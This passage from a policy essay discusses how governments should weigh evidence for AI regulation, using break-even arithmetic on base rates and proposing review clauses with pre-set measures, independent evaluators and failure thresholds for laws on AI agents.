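The two sides are closer on disclosure than their rhetoric suggests. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whom Casper and colleagues criticize, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. They also called for incident reporting and testing, but didn't specify what regulators should do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that evidence should include modelling, historical cases and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. It also recommended policies that generate evidence for later decisions. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after his veto,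 is largely a law of that kind.

People still disagree about how confident a government should be before it adopts or renews a more expensive rule. No single standard can be right for all rules. In the break-even example with a base rate of 5 per cent a year, a rule that halves the risk prevents $500 million of expected damage a year and costs $100 million. It is worth keeping if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of working, so 53 per cent is ample. At a base rate of 0.5 per cent, the rule would not be worth keeping even if it were certain to work. People who seem to disagree about the burden of proof may therefore be disagreeing about the base rate.

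### What a review clause could settle in advance

Legislators can make a later review more informative by deciding, when they write the law, what the review will measure. Poland already does some of this. The OECD notes that Polish officials who assess a proposed rule must specify when and how the government will evaluate it.

For a law on AI agents, the clause could specify which precursors companies must count and the measure of exposure to report with them. Companies would have to start counting at least a year before the main duties apply. They would also have to list the precautions they already take, with starting dates, so that a reviewer in 2031 could tell which ones came before the law.

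The time until a review should be counted from when the duties begin, not from when the law enters into force. If the AI Act had set its first full evaluation of the high-risk rules for three years after they began to apply, the Omnibus would have postponed the evaluation when it postponed the rules. Companies should also have to keep their records until the review is over.

Reviewers need some independence from the bodies that propose or enforce the rule. HSE reviews regulations that it enforces, and the European Commission reviews a law that it proposed. Both know the subject well, but either might find it awkward to report that its own work had achieved nothing. A legislature could appoint a separate evaluator with its own budget and legal access to companies' confidential reports. It could also ask a body like Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee to check the evaluator's findings.

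The clause could also state which findings would count against the rule. The expected number of precursors over five years is ten if the hypothetical rule works and 20 if it does nothing. A legislature could decide beforehand to treat 15 or more as evidence of failure. It would then misjudge a working rule about 8 per cent of the time and a useless one about 10 per cent of the time.

Companies that know the threshold have a reason to find 14 precursors instead of 15, so the count should come from auditors who search the logs themselves. The threshold also has to allow for growth in the use of agents. If use doubles, there could be 20 precursors even if the rule works.

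Supporters of a rule should also have to specify what evidence would persuade them to relax it. For a rule against AI models helping with biological weapons, that evidence could be two large laboratory trials in a row in which the newest models, without safeguards, gave novices no meaningful advantage. The trials would have to be much better at detecting an effect than the one in 2025. This commitment would answer the complaint that no evidence could count against the rule.

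No legislature can bind a later one to such commitments, but a legislator who wants to ignore a result both sides accepted in advance will at least have to explain why.

A fixed-term review will most likely find too little evidence to judge the rule, and few review clauses provide for that outcome. A clause could extend the rule for two years and require whoever failed to provide the missing data to do so. If companies had withheld the data, they would gain nothing by withholding them again, because the rule would stay in force. If the regulator had never collected the data, automatic repeal would take the rule's protection away from the public because of the regulator's failure. The clause could instead require the legislature to hold a recorded vote on whether to keep the rule.
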